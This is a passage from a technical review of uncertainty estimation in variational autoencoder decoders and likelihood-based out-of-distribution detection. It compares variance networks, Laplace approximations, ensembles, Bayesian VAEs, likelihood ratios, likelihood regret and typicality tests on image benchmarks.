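Arvanitidis and colleagues also compared likelihoods. They trained one encoder and one decoder mean on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, then fitted two variance functions using the same mean. To estimate log p(x) for held-out digits, they averaged the decoder's density over 10,000 codes drawn from the prior. The ordinary variance network scored −68.3 nats, and the bumps, with 32 centres and a = 1, scored −50.3.

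They attribute the gain to the large variance in empty regions. Miani and colleagues later made the same argument about their MNIST map. But with 784 pixels, raising the output variance at codes whose decoded images look nothing like digits adds a negligible amount to the likelihood.

The 18 nats are more likely to come from codes in or near the data. Thirty-two bumps average the errors over many images, which makes it harder for the variance to shrink around individual ones. The variance also starts to rise at the edge of each cluster, where unusual digits with larger errors are likely to have their codes. The experiment did not test either explanation.

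### Learning the variance from neighbouring points

Detlefsen and colleagues made four changes to the training of variance networks so that the variance would be accurate near the data as well as large elsewhere.

The first concerns how batches are chosen. If a batch contains only one point from some region, the mean can move to match it, leaving no error from which to estimate the variance. Detlefsen and colleagues therefore pick a random point and fill the batch with its nearest neighbours. This favours points that are neighbours of many others, so they divide each point's loss by its probability of selection, which makes the gradient correct on average. The neighbour search is slow for large datasets. On one with 515,000 rows, their method took 2,454 seconds, compared with 139 seconds for an ordinary network.

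They also train only the mean at first, then alternate between updating the mean and updating the variance, so each update treats the other quantity as known.

The third change replaces the single variance with a distribution over variances, which gives a Student-t output like that of Takahashi and colleagues.

The last change fixes the extrapolation. If s² is the learned variance and η a preset large one, the final variance is

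σ² = (1 − ν)·s² + ν·η

The weight ν depends on the distance δ to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data. For a VAE, δ is a distance between codes. The weight follows an S-shaped curve, from 0.001 at δ = 0 towards 1 as δ grows. Training adjusts how quickly ν rises, but the level η is again an assumption.

The combined method had the best test log-likelihood, or tied for it, on ten of thirteen regression datasets. It predicted the mean about as accurately as the other networks, so the gain came from the variance. In separate tests of each change on four datasets, the neighbour sampling and the distribution over variances contributed most. The test points come from the same source as the training points, so the results are only weak evidence of how the variance behaves far from the data.

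An active learning experiment came closer to testing whether the variance shows where data are missing. Each model started with 20% of a dataset and, in each of ten rounds, requested the points where its variance was highest. The combined method's error fell faster than the other methods' on some datasets, and it did about as well as they did on the rest.

Stirn and Knowles could not reproduce the regression gains. They ran the method on ten datasets, and its log-likelihood was below that of an ordinary Gaussian network on all ten. The table shows six datasets from both papers, with higher scores better:

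| Dataset | Ordinary network, Detlefsen and colleagues | Combined method, Detlefsen and colleagues | Ordinary network, Stirn and Knowles | Combined method, Stirn and Knowles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −3.64 | −2.09 | −2.42 | −2.98 |
| Concrete | −4.23 | −1.78 | −3.06 | −3.66 |
| Power plant | −4.26 | −1.19 | −2.82 | −3.26 |
| Superconductivity | −4.92 | −2.43 | −3.51 | −5.21 |
| Wine (red) | −1.19 | 1.21 | −0.92 | −1.04 |
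| Yacht | −4.12 | −0.07 | −1.55 | −3.15 |

Stirn and Knowles were testing a rival to their own method, and the two papers may scale the targets differently, so results can be safely compared only within each paper. But the direction of the difference reverses between the papers on every dataset, so it is unclear how large the gain is, or even whether it exists.

They also found a mistake in the code for one of the original demonstrations, a curve whose noise grows from left to right. The logarithmic term of the Gaussian loss lacked its factor of ½, so the loss was lowest when the variance was half the squared error. Correcting this made the learned variance much more accurate within the data. One aim of the method was to overestimate the variance outside the data, but it did not do so consistently in their runs.

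### Results for autoencoders

Detlefsen and colleagues applied the combined method to VAE decoders, with two latent dimensions for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The test log-likelihoods are averages over three runs:

| Decoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variance network | 1,915 | 1,481 | 1,809 | 3,606 |
| Combined method | 2,018 | 1,567 | 1,891 | 3,614 |

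The difference on SVHN is about as large as the run-to-run error, but the other differences are clear. On the artificial half-moon data, the variance was low along the two moons and high elsewhere. On a grid of MNIST codes, noise hid the images decoded from outside the data, whereas the variance on the other map was smallest there.

The method can also fail badly. When Stirn and Knowles trained it on Fashion-MNIST with η = 10, the network learned to give the preset variance full weight everywhere. The log-likelihood was −1,624 nats, which is what a variance of 10 at every pixel gives. With the same reconstructions, the best shared variance would have scored about 324 nats. Training failed here, since the formula allows much better solutions and Detlefsen and colleagues had found one on the same dataset. But the result shows that a preset ceiling can replace the learned variance even where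 data are plentiful.

Even without that failure, η affects the variance close to the data. Because ν is 0.001 at zero distance, η = 10 adds 0.01 to every variance. This is a large minimum for pixels between 0 and 1, equal to the mean squared error of a good reconstruction.

### A prior on the variance

Stirn and Knowles instead propose a KL penalty that keeps each pixel's distribution over the precision close to a prior, without measuring distance from the data. Each data point adds its own penalty, so the prior keeps its influence however large the dataset is, whereas in most Bayesian models the data eventually outweigh the prior.

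To check that the penalty had improved the images, they trained a version in which the prior always equals the decoder's own output, which makes the penalty zero. On Fashion-MNIST, the typical error per pixel rose to 0.28, from 0.11 under a fixed Gamma prior. However, the log-likelihood was also higher without the penalty, at 2,146 nats compared with 1,202.

The fixed prior gave variances that were too small, though. On average they were about 0.008 below the squared errors, which averaged 0.012, so they were about a third of the correct size. A more flexible prior, a mixture of Gamma distributions that the network learns during training, reduced this bias to 0.0004, with a typical error of 0.10. It also had the best likelihood on five of the ten regression datasets.

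In the demonstration with the noisy curve, the fixed prior was one of only two that consistently overestimated the variance outside the data. But Stirn and Knowles used the true noise levels to fit it, and these are unknown in real applications.

### Why distance between codes is not unfamiliarity

Making the decoder's variance grow with distance from the training codes assumes that distant codes represent unfamiliar data. However, a VAE's likelihood does not determine the distances between codes. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg, 2024) points out that one can deform the latent space almost arbitrarily and adjust the decoder to match, without changing the density the model assigns to any data point.

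Twisting a two-dimensional latent space gives a simple example. Suppose a centre lies at (1, 0) and an image has the code (2, 0), one unit away. The twist rotates each code about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, leaving codes at distance 1 in place and turning those at distance 2 halfway round. The normal prior is the same in every direction, so the model of the data is unchanged. But the image's code is now (−2, 0), three units from the centre. In the one-centre example, its σ would rise from 0.16 to 6.7, although the image is just as similar to the training data as before. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme twist, but milder distortions are common enough that Arvanitidis and colleagues began their paper with one.

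A more serious problem for using the variance to flag unfamiliar images is that the training objective never requires the encoder to give them codes far from those of familiar images. If an unfamiliar image's code lands among those of the training data, a decoder whose variance depends only on the code would give that image a small variance. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the same problem, under the name feature collapse, in networks that extract features for other tasks.

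A common remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains this as a two-sided constraint. In a VAE, this constraint cannot hold for all images, because the encoder has to discard information. With 784 pixels and a two-dimensional code, there are at least 782 independent directions in which a small change to an image leaves its code practically unchanged. The constraint could at most preserve distances among images like those in the training set.

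Distance between codes can still help detect unfamiliar images when combined with other evidence. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) found that an autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar images well even though their codes lie far from the training codes. Detection often improved when they added this distance, scaled by the spread of the codes in each direction, to the reconstruction error. Reconstruction error can in turn reveal an unfamiliar image whose code is ordinary.

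Choosing a distance measure is hard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues, for classifiers and other supervised models, that the best measure depends on the unfamiliar data, which are not available in advance. The decay rates and ceilings in these decoders are also guesses made without those data.

Distances also become less informative as the code gets longer. Suppose the codes fill a 50-dimensional normal prior evenly and a centre lies at the origin. Nearly every code is about 7 units from the centre, and so is nearly every random draw from the prior, whether or not there are training data nearby. With a = 1, the height of the bump typically varies by only about 10% across these points. The variance is therefore almost the same everywhere and does not show where the gaps between training codes are. Detlefsen and colleagues give a similar warning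 about their own method, though they hope that nearest neighbours will be more reliable than distances.

Hauberg, a co-author of both methods, has since called the bumps a heuristic that works poorly beyond a few latent dimensions. He and his co-authors retrained VAEs 30 times on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images each time. The distances varied more from run to run when the uncertainty came from the bumps than when it came from disagreement among several decoders trained on the same data.

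## Uncertainty from disagreement among many decoders

Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data about equally well. Decoders with these weights must produce similar images where data are plentiful, but they can differ elsewhere. Their disagreement can therefore indicate model uncertainty without a network trained to predict it. Miani and colleagues found that a variance network predicted the lowest variance far from any digits, and concluded that uncertainty should perhaps be derived from the model rather than predicted by it.

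### Noise and disagreement in the total variance

Suppose several decoders receive the same code, and decoder m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for one pixel. If one picks a decoder at random and draws the pixel from its Gaussian, the variance of the result is

total variance = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

The average of the σₘ² is the predicted noise, and the variance of the μₘ measures the disagreement. The table applies the formula to five decoders at two codes:

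| Code | Means from the five decoders | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.00004 | 0.010 |
| Far from the data | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.082 |

Far from the data, each decoder predicts a fifth of the variance it predicts near the data, yet the total is eight times larger.

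The formula misses any error that all the decoders share. If all five predict 0.5 for a pixel whose value is 0.9, the variance of the means is zero. Five decoders also give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. If the means of all plausible decoders follow a Gaussian, the variance estimated from five of them has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance. With 100 decoders, this falls to about 14%.

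The simplest way to get several decoders is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights, which produces an ensemble. Dropout needs only one training run. It switches off random units during training and afterwards, so each pass through the network uses a slightly different decoder. A Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over the weights, updates it with the data to get a posterior, and draws decoders from the posterior.

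### A Gaussian over the weights

The exact posterior of a neural network is far too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*. The gradient of the loss is zero there, so nearby the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss L, which measure its curvature. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so the approximation is a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. If the weights are uncorrelated, a weight with a curvature of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with a curvature of 1 has a standard deviation of 1.

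For a Gaussian decoder with variance σ², the curvature is roughly JᵀJ/σ², summed over the training data, plus the prior precision. J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Weight changes that would alter the training outputs therefore have a small variance, while those that would not keep the prior variance.

A straight line f(x) = ax + b with one training point at x = 1 shows how this works. Suppose the prior gives a and b a variance of 1 each. The training point determines a + b, but not a − b, so the line can still pivot around that point. The variance of the predicted mean is then:

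| Input x | With σ² = 1 | With σ² = 0.01 | As σ² goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the training point) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 8.1 | 8 |

Without a variance network, the disagreement among decoders grows with distance from the data, but it still depends on the decoder variance σ². At σ² = 1, the variance across decoders at x = 5 is 21 times its value at the training point, compared with about 800 times at σ² = 0.01.

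### The Laplacian autoencoder

Miani and colleagues applied this approximation to an autoencoder in 2022. Their Laplacian autoencoder has no KL term or variance network, and its decoder variance is fixed at 1. The Gaussian is over the weights of both the encoder and the decoder, so sampled networks can produce different codes for the same image as well as different reconstructions.

One version fits the Gaussian after training an ordinary autoencoder. The other fits it during training, by repeating these steps:

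1. Draw one network from the current Gaussian.
2. Measure its squared reconstruction error on a batch of images.
3. Use the gradient of this error to move the centre of the Gaussian.
4. Multiply the old curvature by 1 − α, where α is a small number, and add the curvature for the current batch.

Training on sampled networks favours a central network if nearby networks also reconstruct the data well. Miani and colleagues also tried a standard method that learns each weight's variance by gradient descent, but found it too brittle to fit the models.

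They compared the two versions using small networks with a two-dimensional code. "Diagonal" curvature ignores correlations between weights, while the Kronecker-factored approximation keeps some of those within each layer. Lower scores are better:

| Curvature | When fitted | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error of the average reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker-factored | Afterwards | 9,683.9 | 121.6 |
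| Exact diagonal | Afterwards | 283.3 | 27.1 |
| Approximate diagonal | Afterwards | 232.0 | 26.6 |
| Exact diagonal | During training | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| Approximate diagonal | During training | 25.9 | 25.8 |

The reported negative log-likelihood appears to be the average squared error of the individual networks, without the usual factor of ½ or the constant. If so, subtracting the squared error of the average reconstruction leaves the variance of the networks' means, summed over all pixels. With the exact diagonal fitted afterwards, this variance is 256 for familiar images, or 0.33 per pixel for 784 pixels. Values between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 0.25, so the implied disagreement among the sampled networks is impossibly large.

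With the Gaussian fitted during training, the excess was about 0.1 (0.0001 per pixel), within the run-to-run error. The actual squared error was about 0.033 per pixel, so disagreement explained almost none of the error on familiar images. The noise term has to account for the rest, but it is fixed at 1, about thirty times too large. Setting σ² to the mean squared error after training would correct the total without changing the sampled networks.

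The number α also affects how much the networks disagree. With α = 0.0001, as in the paper's appendix, the accumulated curvature settles at about 10,000 times the curvature of one batch. If each update adds the summed curvature of 64 images, the total counts each of the 55,000 training images nearly twelve times. This is equivalent to counting each image once with a decoder variance of 0.086 instead of 1, which happens to be closer to the actual error. The main text instead sets α equal to the learning rate, which the appendix gives as 0.001. That would count each image about once and make the weight variance roughly ten times larger, apart from any effect on the training itself.

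### Calibration on half-hidden digits

Miani and colleagues also tested whether the networks could represent ambiguity. They replaced the top half of each MNIST digit with noise, so that a 5 could also be read as a 3. They then encoded and decoded the image repeatedly while keeping the visible half fixed. Finally, they ran a simple digit classifier on the completed images and averaged its predictions.

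The table shows how well calibrated the classifier was, as the average and the largest gap between its confidence and its accuracy:

| Method | Squared error | Classifier accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | – | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| VAE | 104.7 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Autoencoder with dropout | 106.1 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble of five autoencoders | 96.2 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
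| Laplacian, fitted afterwards | 101.6 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Laplacian, fitted during training | 99.6 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The five-model ensemble nearly matched the Laplacian autoencoder fitted during training, with the same accuracy and average gap, a larger maximum gap, and better reconstructions. The main advantage of the Laplacian autoencoder is therefore that it needs only one training run. The test measures the classifier's calibration, so it doesn't show whether the disagreement about a pixel matches the error there.

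### When familiar images cause more disagreement

Miani and colleagues tested the methods on unfamiliar images by training the networks on Fashion-MNIST and then giving them MNIST digits. For the Laplacian autoencoder fitted during training, the variance of either the codes or the reconstructions could distinguish the two datasets. Dropout also separated them well, but its variance was higher for the familiar Fashion-MNIST images than for the unfamiliar digits.

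If an output is the sum of contributions from many units, and dropout switches off each unit with probability 0.2, the variance of the output is 0.25 times the sum of the squared contributions. Doubling every contribution therefore quadruples the variance, whether or not there are training data nearby. Clothes usually fill more of the image than pen strokes do, which could produce larger contributions, but the experiment did not test this.

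Ensembles also do not guarantee higher uncertainty for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Networks with the same design and training data can extrapolate in the same way, and will then produce similar outputs for an unfamiliar image.

### Bayesian VAEs

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) samples decoders from the posterior by adding noise to the training updates. The noise keeps the weights moving among solutions that fit the data, and the method saves a copy of them after each pass through the data. One version uses a single encoder, while the other samples encoders too.

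They measure disagreement about the likelihood of an image rather than about its pixels. The score divides each model's density for the image by the sum of all the models' densities, which gives weights wₘ that add up to 1. The score is then

1 / (sum of the wₘ²)

With five models, the score is 5 if all assign the image the same density, and close to 1 if one assigns it a much higher density than the others do. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

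For a Gaussian decoder, this score depends heavily on σ². Suppose one of five models reconstructs an image with a total squared error 0.2 lower than the others, and the models are otherwise equal. At σ² = 0.01, that model's log-density is 10 nats higher and the score is almost exactly 1, which counts as complete disagreement. At σ² = 1, the same reconstructions give a difference of only 0.1 nats and a score of 4.99, which counts as near-perfect agreement.

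The table shows how well the scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images (0.5 is chance). In the last column, the unfamiliar images came from two types of clothing left out of training:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Held-out clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAE, one encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Bayesian VAE, sampled encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
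| Log-likelihood of one VAE | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Ensemble of five VAEs | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |

Disagreement among the decoders identified unfamiliar images far better than the plain likelihood, which often fails at this. Disagreement was much less reliable for the held-out clothes, which resemble the training data more closely. Sampling encoders helped when the datasets were very different, because a single encoder may give an unfamiliar image an ordinary code on which all the decoders agree.

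The ensemble used a different score, the average log-likelihood minus its variance across the five models, so the comparison changes both the models and the score. The poor ensemble result therefore does not show that ensembles disagree in the wrong places. Running the disagreement score on the ensemble would have separated the two effects.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato also tried to identify unfamiliar codes, which is closer to the problem of decoder variance in empty regions. They drew 10,000 codes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 in each dimension, compared with 1 for the prior. Because nobody knows which of these codes should count as familiar, they decoded each code, measured how much five image classifiers disagreed about the result, and labelled the half with the least disagreement as familiar. Their score predicted these labels better than two alternatives,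 one based on distance and one on the density of the training codes. However, nearly all the codes, including those labelled familiar, lie far outside the prior, so the test mainly shows that two measures of disagreement are related.

### Flagging unfamiliar content in skin images

López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content*, use a simpler weight distribution that scales to larger networks. They find the k directions in weight space with the highest curvature, store them as the columns of a matrix U, and use the covariance

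I − UUᵀ

The weights cannot move along the k stored directions and have a variance of 1 in every other direction. In the straight-line example, this fixes a + b and leaves a − b free, which gives the variances in the table's last column. An earlier algorithm, Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty, makes the method practical by storing a compressed version of U.

Computing a variance for every output would still take too long, because a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 outputs, each needing its own calculation. López-Pérez and colleagues therefore use 500 random combinations of the outputs to estimate only the sum of the variances, which gives one uncertainty score per image.

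They trained VAEs on three sets of 1,668 skin photographs, one with only light skin, one with only dark skin, and one with equal numbers of both. The score correlated strongly with reconstruction error and followed the differences in error between skin tones, but the encoder's variance did not. On a separate collection of 4,901 images from sub-Saharan Africa, both the error and the score rose with darker skin.

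However, one can measure the reconstruction error directly for an image that is already available, so a score that tracks this error adds little. The score also remained higher for dark skin when the VAE had trained only on dark skin, so missing training data cannot fully explain the difference. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that the dark-skin images may have been more varied.

The VAE reproduced rulers, ink marks and patches in images from another dataset with little error, but a map of the uncertainty in each pixel highlighted them. This is useful because such objects often correlate with the diagnosis, and a diagnostic model may learn to rely on them. The evidence is four example images, and in two of them the skin lesion also had high uncertainty, though less than the foreign objects. The study did not compare the maps with those from an ensemble or a decoder with a learned variance.

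### Memory, computing time and the prior

Storage rules out a full covariance matrix for all but very small networks. For one million weights at four bytes per number, the requirements are:

| What one has to store | Size |
|---|---|
| One network | 4 MB |
| One network and a variance for each weight | 8 MB |
| Five networks | 20 MB |
| 100 directions in weight space, uncompressed | 400 MB |
| Full covariance matrix | 4 TB |

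An ensemble of five takes five training runs but little extra code. Dropout adds almost nothing to training, but needs repeated passes through the network for each image. A diagonal Gaussian takes little storage, but computing its curvature can take a lot of memory and time. In a test by Miani and colleagues, the exact diagonal exhausted 11 GB of graphics memory at about 36 by 36 colour pixels. Their approximation also ignores correlations between features in the same layer, so its memory use and running time grow in proportion to the number of pixels. López-Pérez and colleagues use one score per image, but still describe the computational demands of pixel maps as their main limitation for high-resolution and three-dimensional images.

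Researchers have since applied the approach to diffusion models. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a Bayesian score filtered out poor images much better than earlier uncertainty scores, but was only competitive with methods that do not use uncertainty.

The disagreement depends on the prior even with more computing power, because the weights keep their prior variance in directions that the training data do not constrain. Doubling the prior variance in the straight-line example doubles every value in the last column. The ranking of inputs stays the same, so the disagreement can still identify the least familiar ones, but its size is not an error bar unless someone checks it against real errors.

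One can choose the prior variance by maximising an estimate of the marginal likelihood, as Miani and colleagues did for the version fitted after training. They warn that this tends to make the model overconfident about outliers. An existing remedy adds a penalty computed on unfamiliar data, but it requires examples of such data in advance.

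## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar images

A decoder's variance depends only on the latent code, so it cannot reflect anything about an image that the code leaves out. The marginal likelihood p(x) depends on the image itself, and training makes it high for the training data, so it seems natural to treat any image with a low p(x) as unfamiliar. Christopher Bishop proposed this test in 1994, and it needs only one model and no labels.

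### Unfamiliar images with a higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the test can rank images backwards. Most of their experiments used Glow, a flow model, which maps images to noise through an invertible function and can therefore compute its likelihood exactly. The table gives the negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel value, so lower numbers mean a higher likelihood:

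| Training set | New images from the same source | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |

The log-likelihood of an average digit was about 611 nats higher than that of an average piece of clothing, and the SVHN house numbers averaged about 2,290 nats higher than the CIFAR-10 photographs. SVHN also had higher likelihoods than CelebA faces or ImageNet photographs when Glow was trained on those datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all. Averaging the likelihoods of five models did not help, and neither would stopping early, because the gap was present throughout training. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failure.

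The VAEs that Nalisnick and colleagues tested failed on both pairs in the table. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) gives figures for VAEs of the same type. Clothes scored 3.20 bits and digits 2.18, while CIFAR-10 scored 4.12 and SVHN 3.63. Using the likelihood as a detector gave an AUROC of 0.20 on the first pair and 0.19 on the second. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image is rated more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and values near 0 mean the ranking is reversed.

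The failure is sometimes milder. In the comparison by Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, the single VAE's ranking was close to chance on the first pair, not reversed.

### How the decoder variance enters the score

With a Gaussian decoder, an error of 0.5 in one pixel lowers the log-density by 0.25/(2σ²), which is 12.5 nats at σ² = 0.01 and 1,250 nats at σ² = 0.0001. If the decoder predicts the pixel exactly, the smaller variance raises the log-density by only 2.3 nats.

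A few nearly constant pixels can therefore decide the result. Suppose a decoder with per-pixel variances has σ² = 0.0001 at ten corner pixels that are black in every training image, and σ² = 0.01 at the other 774. Squared error lowers the log-likelihood of a familiar image with errors of typical size by about 392 nats in total. A single corner pixel at 0.5 lowers it by 1,250 nats, so an image with such a pixel scores below the familiar one even if every other pixel is reconstructed perfectly. An unfamiliar image with black corners loses nothing at those pixels, whatever it shows in the middle.

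A shared variance does not give some pixels more weight than others, but it can still change which of two images has the higher score. The logarithmic part is the same for every image, so the ranking by ELBO depends on S/(2σ²) plus the KL term, where S is the total squared error. Suppose a familiar, detailed image has S = 7.84 and a KL term of 20 nats. An unfamiliar, smooth image is easier to reconstruct, with S = 3.84, but its code is unusual and its KL term is 60 nats. Leaving out the part they share, the scores are:

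| σ² | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 | −62 |
| 0.05 | −98 | −98 |
| 0.01 | −412 | −252 |

At σ² = 1 the unfamiliar image looks suspicious, but at σ² = 0.01 it looks more normal than the familiar one, even though the networks and images are the same in every row. Someone who fixes the variance by hand is therefore also choosing, probably unknowingly, how much an unusual code counts against an image.

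### Why the training set matters

The failure occurs in only one direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. A one-pixel example shows why. Suppose the pixel has the same mean in two datasets but a standard deviation of 0.3 in one and 0.01 in the other, and a Gaussian is fitted to each. Under the wide Gaussian, the narrow dataset's average log-likelihood is about 0.5 nats higher than the wide dataset's. Under the narrow Gaussian, the wide dataset's average is about 450 nats lower than the narrow dataset's. In this example, low likelihood therefore identifies unfamiliar data only when the model is trained on the less varied dataset.

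Nalisnick and colleagues derive the general version by approximating log p(x) with a quadratic around the mean of the data. If the two datasets have the same mean, and one ignores correlations between pixels, then

average log p(new) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ Σ cᵢ (vᵢ,new − vᵢ,training)

Here vᵢ is the variance of pixel i in each dataset, and cᵢ is the curvature of log p(x) in that pixel, which is negative near a peak. New data with smaller variances therefore get a higher likelihood. For a Gaussian decoder at a fixed code, cᵢ = −1/σᵢ², so a small decoder variance increases the difference in likelihood. They applied the formula to a simplified Glow and found that SVHN gets a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the weights. They say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As a check, they moved pixel values toward mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, and the likelihood of both datasets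 rose.

This explains the direction of the effect better than its size. SVHN's pixel variances are 11% to 21% smaller than CIFAR-10's, depending on the colour channel. Under a model that fits a separate Gaussian to every pixel value of CIFAR-10, this difference would put SVHN's log-likelihood roughly 270 nats above CIFAR-10's, about an eighth of the gap for the full Glow model. The rest of the gap must come from how pixels relate to one another.

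Smooth images benefit from those relations, because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours or from a short code. But a VAE must also be able to produce the image. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, uniform images scored 2.49 bits under the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, far better than the CIFAR-10 images. They scored 4.21 under the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, worse than the Fashion-MNIST images, probably because a decoder trained on clothes against a black background never learned to fill the whole frame with grey.

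### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. Under their model of Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. They therefore train a second model on copies of the training images in which they replace a random 10% to 20% of the pixels, which destroys the objects but keeps the general statistics. The score is

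log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels. With PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothes against digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They tuned the second model on other unfamiliar images, such as NotMNIST letters for the first pair, so the method was not entirely free of examples of what it should detect.

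A Gaussian decoder with per-pixel variances could easily break the assumption of equal backgrounds. If a pixel is always black and is replaced with a random value in 10% of the copies, its variance in the copies is about 0.03. If the main decoder has σ² = 0.0001 there, an error of 0.5 lowers the log-likelihood by 1,250 nats under the main model and by about 3 under the background model. Subtracting the two removes almost none of the penalty, so the nearly constant pixels still determine the result.

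Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per pixel value, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with the first term also in bits per pixel value, and a high score marks an image as unfamiliar. The compressor acts as a general model of all images, so this is again a likelihood ratio. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and its likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. With Glow, the score raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736.

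### Likelihood regret

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues tested a VAE. Xiao and colleagues did, found that both methods failed on some datasets, and designed a score for VAEs:

1. Compute the ELBO of the image in the usual way.
2. Keep the decoder fixed, and optimise the encoder's output for this one image.
3. Subtract the first ELBO from the improved one.

The difference is the likelihood regret, and a high value marks the image as unfamiliar. Since the decoder does not change, log p(x) is the same before and after the optimisation and cancels. The regret is therefore the amount by which the optimisation narrowed the gap between the ELBO and log p(x). Despite its name, it measures how badly the encoder handles the image, not how likely the image is, which may be why it avoids the reversed rankings.

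The table compares the scores on VAEs, by AUROC:

| Score | Clothes against digits | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CIFAR-10 against uniform images | CIFAR-10 against noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.201 | 0.193 | 0.465 | 0.258 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.924 | 0.265 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 1 |
| Complexity (PNG) | 0.946 | 0.912 | 0.641 | 1 | 0.032 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.988 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

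Regret was not always the best, but it never failed completely. Its weakest results were on faces and on LSUN (AUROC 0.691), a set of scene photographs whose textures resemble CIFAR-10's. The optimisation had to be restricted to the encoder. When Xiao and colleagues also let the decoder adapt, it could fit any image, and the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195.

The complexity score's reported failure on noise is doubtful. The VAE scored 5.98 bits per value on the noise images, but no probability model can average below 8 bits per value on independent, uniformly random 8-bit values. Either the noise was less random than that, for instance because all three colour channels had the same value, or the likelihoods were wrong.

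### Typicality tests

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) questions the assumption that familiar images have the highest density. In a standard normal distribution with 784 dimensions, the log-density is highest at the centre, about 392 nats above that of a typical draw. The log-density of draws has a standard deviation of only about 20 nats, so practically none land near the centre, and a point there is suspicious because its density is too high.

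A typicality test therefore rejects in both directions. If H is the average of −log p(x) over familiar images, it flags a batch of M images when

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

for some tolerance ε. This detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed. As Serrà and colleagues point out, however, the method needs a batch of inputs of the same type. A single image passes whenever its likelihood falls in the familiar range, and for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 that probably includes many faces and scenes, since their likelihoods gave AUROCs close to 0.5.

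The decoder variance also affects H. If a decoder has overfitted so that its error on new data is four times σ², as in the earlier example, new 784-pixel images of the familiar kind score about 1,180 nats below the training images. A test that computes H from the training set would reject nearly all of them, so H should come from held-out images.

### Nobody in these studies tested σ²

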